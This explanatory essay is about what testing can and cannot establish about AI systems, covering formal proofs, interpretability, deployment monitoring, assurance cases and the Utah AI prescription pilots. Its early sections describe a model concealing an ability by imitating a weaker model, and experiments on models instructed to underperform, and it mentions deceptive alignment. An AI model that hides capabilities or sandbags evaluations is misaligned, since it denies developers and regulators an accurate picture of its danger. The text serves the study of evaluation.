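In *What Lies Beyond Perception* (October 2026), Mahran asks what an evaluator can learn about a model that may be hiding an ability. Mahran describes the evaluator and the model by which inputs each can tell apart. For each of them, inputs that look the same form a cell, and the cells form a partition of all the inputs. The main assumption is that an evaluator or model that can't tell two inputs apart must respond to both in the same way.

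A small version of Mahran's own example has four inputs. Each is a solution to a mathematics problem, with valid or flawed reasoning and a final answer of 3 or 8. The judge reads only the final answer, so it sorts the solutions into two cells, one for each answer. In what Mahran calls the echo test, the judge sends a solution to a model and accepts any reply with the same final answer.

Three models take the test. The first reads both the reasoning and the answer but hides that it reads the reasoning. The second reads only the answer. The third reads the reasoning but mistakes every 8 for a 3.

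| Solution sent | What the judge sees | Reply of the model that hides its ability | Reply of the model that reads only answers | Reply of the model that misreads 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, 3 | 3 | Valid, 3 | Valid, 3 | Valid, 3 |
| Flawed, 3 | 3 | Valid, 3 | Valid, 3 | Flawed, 3 |
| Valid, 8 | 8 | Valid, 8 | Valid, 8 | Valid, 3 (fails) |
| Flawed, 8 | 8 | Valid, 8 | Valid, 8 | Flawed, 3 (fails) |

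The model that misreads 8 must fail, because it has to give the same reply to both valid solutions and the judge expects a 3 for one and an 8 for the other. The other two models pass, which shows that both can tell 3 from 8. But the judge can't determine whether either of them reads the reasoning, because their replies are identical.

Mahran proves both results in general. A model that can make every distinction its evaluator makes can pass any test the evaluator can grade, as long as each question has an acceptable answer. It can also behave exactly like a weaker model that makes only the evaluator's distinctions. A model that misses one of the evaluator's distinctions fails the echo test if the evaluator tries both inputs that the model confuses. Testing can therefore show that a model makes a distinction, but can't show that it doesn't unless the model cooperates.

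Adding a second judge who checks the reasoning helps only partly. Together, the two judges can tell all four solutions apart, so a cooperative model can prove that it reads the reasoning by returning each solution unchanged. But if the model that hides its ability keeps giving the replies in the table, it fails on both flawed solutions, just like the model that really reads only answers, and the judges still can't tell whether it is hiding its ability or lacks it. Adding a judge who makes no new distinctions wouldn't help at all.

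The theory also shows how a test for concealment can identify the wrong model. If the original judge treated failure on the echo test as a sign of concealment, it would flag the honest model that misreads 8 and clear the one that is hiding an ability.

Mahran sets out several limits. A program can tell inputs apart without being able to use the difference. For example, one that copies its input passes every echo test without understanding anything. A language model that can repeat its prompt can already tell any two prompts apart in this sense, so the result about unavoidable failure rarely applies to it. Real perception is also a matter of degree, and nobody can try every input. If replies are random, a model that confuses two inputs can pass on both by luck, with a probability of at most one quarter. If the evaluator tries each input five times, the probability of passing every time is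 below one in a thousand.

The theorem shows that perfect concealment is possible, but not that any model achieves it. To imitate a weaker model exactly, a model has to predict how the weaker model would behave on every question, including its typical mistakes. An evaluator can detect an imperfect imitation, but only if they know how a genuinely weaker model behaves.

The theorem also applies only to a model that stays the same. Mahran cites experiments in which Tice and colleagues added random noise to the weights of models instructed to underperform. Scores rose significantly in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark, which is consistent with the noise disrupting the underperformance before it destroyed the models' ability.

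This matters for claims that a model is too weak to be dangerous. A model that fails every question about making a poison may lack the knowledge or may be withholding it. The test still shows how the model behaved under those conditions, which is enough to report a failure rate. But a developer who concludes from the answers alone that the model couldn't help a poisoner is assuming that it would have answered correctly if it could.

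### What each argument leaves open

| Argument | Assumptions | Claim it rules out | Claim it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite evidence | The tester sees finitely many outputs and excludes no program in advance | Passed tests alone prove a program correct | Tests can find faults, and random tests can bound a failure rate |
| Howden | One procedure must work for every program | A procedure can always find a test set that exposes any fault | Such test sets can be found for particular programs or narrower classes |
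| Rice's theorem | Programs have unlimited time and memory, and the property concerns their behaviour | One algorithm can decide the property for every program | Someone can prove it for a particular program |
| Agarwal | Networks may be as hard to verify as possible, or the tester sees only outputs | A fast check can certify every aligned system and no others | Slow checks, limited input ranges and statistical evidence can support narrower claims |
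| Gumbau Mezquita | Systems can carry out any computation and rewrite themselves freely | One algorithm can predict for every system whether its next change preserves safety | Particular systems can have lasting certificates, and developers can test each new version |
| Arvan | Evidence is finite, and nothing else makes one rule more plausible than another | Tests can prove which goal a model has learned | Other evidence can make some goals much more plausible than others |
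| Panigrahy and Sharan | Safety allows no false claims, and an AGI must match people on every provable problem | A system can be safe, trusted and an AGI | A very capable system can have a low error rate or abstain on some questions |
| Mahran | A model responds only to differences it perceives and may imitate a weaker model exactly | Answers alone can show that an uncooperative model lacks an ability | Answers can show that a model draws a distinction |

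## What other evidence can make up for the limits of testing?

Passed tests support a claim about a failure rate only if they have a usable oracle, a sample that resembles real use, and enough cases. A developer who lacks one of these can sometimes compensate with other evidence. Giving the model a narrower task can create an oracle. A mathematical proof can cover every input, but only for a property someone has written down. Researchers can inspect a model's internals for things its answers don't reveal, and a company can sample real use by checking outputs after deployment.

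### A short list of acne treatments

In October 2026 Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for acne. An adult fills in a questionnaire and scans their face, and the system recommends a treatment. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the system can choose only from preapproved treatments that patients apply to the skin, and it doesn't handle severe acne.

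These restrictions reduce the amount of testing needed. A general chatbot asked about acne might suggest any drug, including one that is dangerous in pregnancy. If Nolla's software enforces the list, nobody has to test how often the system prescribes something that isn't on it. Testers still have to check whether a listed treatment suits a particular patient. Physicians answer such questions every day, so they can act as the oracle.

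Lund (2026) gives the company's account of the three stages in *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'*. Two physicians independently approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. The system then prescribes on its own for up to 500 patients, and a physician reviews every case afterwards. In the last stage, a physician reviews a 10 percent sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation. ASCO AI in Oncology describes a weekly sample instead. To advance, the company needs 95 percent agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

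Suppose physicians review 500 cases and find no error. By the 3/n rule, the error rate is below about 0.6 percent with 95 percent confidence, which still allows up to 60 wrong prescriptions among the next 10,000 patients. If the 500 include the first 100 patients, whose prescriptions a physician approved in advance, only 400 were treated without prior approval, and the bound for them is 0.75 percent. The review can also miss rare conditions. If one user in 10,000 has a condition that looks like acne but needs a specialist, there is a 95 percent chance that none of the 500 patients has it.

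The pilot's target is only 95 percent agreement, so physicians could reject 25 of 500 prescriptions and the pilot would still meet it. The upper bound on the rejection rate would then be about 7 percent. Some rejected prescriptions might be acceptable, though, because physicians also disagree with each other.

Another Utah pilot, in which a company called Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions, suggests how often physicians disagree. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians agreed with 91 percent of the renewals the AI recommended, while Human Progress reports that at least one of two physicians agreed in 97 percent of cases. If both figures describe the same cases, with two reviews each, both physicians agreed with the AI in 85 percent (2 × 91 − 97) and disagreed with each other in 12 percent. The sample was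 small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, so the state has started an independent review.

Utah has not treated the acne system as proven either. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) relaxes certain rules for twelve months, states that this is not an endorsement, and bars the company from disclaiming liability for harm caused by the system's outputs.

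Narrowing a task narrows the evidence just as much. Five hundred good acne prescriptions are hardly any evidence about oral drugs, let alone about the brother's unpaid loan. A developer could narrow that request too, for instance to the deadline for recovering the debt, but that wouldn't tell the user what to do about their brother.

### Proofs about 123 libraries

A proof can cover every input a system might receive, including those a tester never tried. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), written with the formal methods company Theorem, describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for crashes by running code on huge numbers of generated inputs.

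EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs about 239 small test programs that call the libraries. The proofs address whether each compiled program exits normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. There are more than 10 to the power of 150 million such inputs, so testing could not have covered them all. The guarantee assumes that a mathematical model of the chip and operating system is accurate.

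Claude wrote 180 million lines of proofs, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) adds that the specifications came from automatically converting the existing tests, and that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs those tests had missed.

This conversion was possible because crashes served as an implicit oracle, so nobody had to specify what each library should do. But a library that unpacks compressed files could return the wrong file every time and still satisfy the property, as long as it exits normally. Ruling this out requires a description of the right output. One compression format has such a description in its published standard, and OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for the format follows it.

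Most software has nothing comparable. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that when programs break the implicit rules for how they should work, they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. A prover can't help until someone makes those rules explicit, which moves the oracle problem from judging outputs to writing the specification.

Relying on a specification is often worthwhile because people can review one specification instead of millions of outputs. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system that proved security properties of the code behind the messaging service Signal. Its 6.5 million lines of proof depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the specifications and a description of how the chip works. Those lines are 1/250 the length of the proof,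 but they are still a lot of dense mathematics to check.

A mistake in those lines can make a valid proof worthless. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe a model that had to translate a deliberately false statement into Lean. The statement was that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The model declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. A statement with an impossible premise is automatically true, so the false claim became provable. In another study they cite, 89.5 percent of an agent's formal statements compiled, but only 60.5 percent matched the intended meaning.

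Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in stressing how much skill it takes, but their examples are convincing. They also warn that a model may write a formal description that doesn't match the program it describes. The proofs about Signal and the 123 libraries largely avoid this problem because they are about the compiled code itself.

Nobody has such a specification for advice about the loan, but developers can prove properties of the ordinary software around a model. For the acne system, they could prove that no prescription outside the list reaches a pharmacy, whatever the model outputs.

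### Inspecting the internals

Inspecting a model's internals might reveal things that its answers don't, such as a hidden ability. The kind of probe that Srivastava proposes might also reveal a trigger that the tests never included.

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey mechanistic interpretability, which studies the computations inside a network. They argue that behavioural tests and behaviour-based training are not robust to failures such as deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while pursuing a different goal. But they say it is unclear whether current methods for studying internals are suitable and sufficient for the crucial failures that other methods handle badly.

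Different methods establish different things. A probe can show that some information is present in a network. For example, researchers have used probes to read off sentence length and grammatical categories. But a successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information.

To find out whether a model uses some information, researchers have to change its internal state and see whether its behaviour changes, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. This gives good evidence about the inputs they tried, but weaker evidence about other inputs, where the model may rely on a different mechanism.

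Showing that something is absent from a model is much harder than showing that it is present. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's activations down into many separate features, which researchers try to label. The failure modes that Barez and colleagues list include features that change when researchers repeat the training with a different random seed, and concepts that split into several features. If researchers find no feature for deceiving the user, the model may have none, or the method may have missed it.

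These methods also have an oracle problem, because nobody has a verified account of what a large network is computing to check explanations against. Researchers can test an explanation by using it to predict what the model will do, but then they need to judge outputs again. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from a partial or incorrect understanding as one of the risks of this approach. The approach also requires access to the model's weights, which most outside evaluators of commercial models don't have.

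### Checking outputs in use

Some checks can run before an output has any effect. A proof checker can reject an invalid proof, and a physician can stop a prescription. For most other outputs, the company finds out about a failure only after a user has received the output.

Monitoring a model in use has a large advantage over testing because it covers real requests, including ones that no tester thought of. Suppose a chatbot answers 10 million requests a day and fails in a particular way once in a million replies. A test of 100,000 requests will probably miss this failure. In use it happens about ten times a day, so a monitor that detects half of the cases will first detect one after about five hours on average.

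Someone still has to recognise a bad reply. If the monitor also flags 1 percent of good replies, reviewers face about 100,000 false alarms a day and five real cases. Reviewing a random sample takes less work but can miss errors. In the last stage of the Utah pilot, reviewers check a 10 percent sample. If ten patients receive a wrong prescription and none reports a side effect, there is a 35 percent chance that the sample includes none of them.

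Users' complaints miss some failures too. A rash appears within days and the patient will probably connect it with the cream, but a user who gets poor advice about the loan may never learn that another approach would have worked.

Because failures affect real people, it makes sense to expand a system's use gradually. By the 3/n rule, after n cases without a failure, the next m cases could include up to 3m/n failures on average. If the acne system went from 100 clean cases to 500, the bound would be 12 failures among the 400 new cases. If it then went straight to 50,000, the bound would be nearly 300. Growing fivefold each time keeps the bound at 12 per stage, provided each stage is free of failures and the patients remain similar. If a single failure would be a disaster, no expansion schedule makes this risk acceptable.

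### Combining the evidence in an assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system meets a stated claim in a stated setting. Engineers in fields such as nuclear power and railways have used assurance cases for decades. The writer lists the assumptions and splits the main claim into smaller ones until evidence can directly support each one. A critic can then challenge a particular step instead of arguing about whether the system is safe in general.

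An assurance case for the acne system might claim that a dermatologist would call at most 1 percent of next year's prescriptions wrong. It could have four parts:

| Part of the claim | Possible evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The system prescribes only listed treatments | A proof about the code that enforces the list | The specification covers the drug but leaves out the dose |
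| It chooses wrongly in at most 0.6 percent of cases | 500 reviews without an error | The reviewers miss a kind of error |
| Next year's patients resemble the first 500 | Records of who uses the app | Advertising attracts patients with other conditions |
| The system stays the same | Records of every change | The company updates the model |

All four parts of the argument must be true. If each has a 5 percent chance of being false, the argument has up to a 20 percent chance of failing.

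A developer can also back one claim with two separate arguments, so that the claim still has support if one of them fails. But if both arguments depend on the same doubtful assumption, the second may add little, just as a second judge adds little when it makes the same mistakes as the first.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model never fails in a certain way, and a 90 percent chance that it fails this way 1 percent of the time. A model judge grades 1,000 test replies. The developer is 90 percent sure that the judge can detect this failure. Otherwise the judge misses it every time. All 1,000 replies pass. This result was certain if the model never fails this way. If the model fails 1 percent of the time, the result had about a 10 percent chance, almost entirely because the judge might be unable to detect the failure. The odds that the model never fails this way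 therefore rise tenfold, from 1:9 to 10:9, or a probability of 53 percent.

The same judge then monitors 1,000 replies in use and again finds nothing. The probability stays at 53 percent however many more replies the judge grades, because a judge that missed the failure in testing will also miss it in use. If the new result were independent evidence, the odds would rise tenfold again and the probability would be 92 percent. Checking the judge would help far more than having it grade more replies. If it catches even one planted failure of this kind, the developer can rule out that the judge is blind to such failures, and the probability that the model is perfect rises above 99.9 percent.

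In *The Use of Multilegged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims for Software-Based Systems* (2007), Littlewood and Wright combined an argument from testing with one from verification. In one plausible example, adding the verification argument cut the remaining doubt to a third. In others, adding an entirely favourable verification argument lowered overall confidence. This can happen because surprisingly good results may mean that the checks are faulty.

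Different pieces of evidence about a language model often share assumptions in this way. Developers may use one judge to grade the tests, monitor the deployed model and label the examples for a probe. If a model writes both a specification and the code that has to satisfy it, it may misread the requirement the same way in both. Even human reviewers share training and habits, as the programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment did. The table's second row also relies on its third, since 500 clean reviews are weak evidence about patients of a different kind.

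### Standards and official guidance

Official documents identify most of these problems but leave the hard decisions to the tester. ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, published *Guidelines on the testing of AI-based systems* (ISO/IEC TR 29119-11) in 2020. It lists the test oracle problem as a challenge for AI and describes ways around it, including metamorphic testing and comparison with a second system. It also describes coverage measures based on combinations of input values and on neurons. As an ISO technical report, it provides information but sets no requirements.

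ISO and IEC have since started a series on testing AI, ISO/IEC 42119. Its overview, published in 2025, builds on the general standards for software testing. The overview is a technical specification, a type of document ISO uses for subjects that are still developing.

In the United States, NIST published a draft, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, in January 2026. It covers how to choose a benchmark, run the test and report the results, and advises evaluators to decide what they want to measure before they choose a benchmark. NIST's separate report on statistical models deals with sampling. The International Network's advice to check automated judges against people comes closest to addressing the missing oracle, but it doesn't settle whose judgement should count when people disagree.
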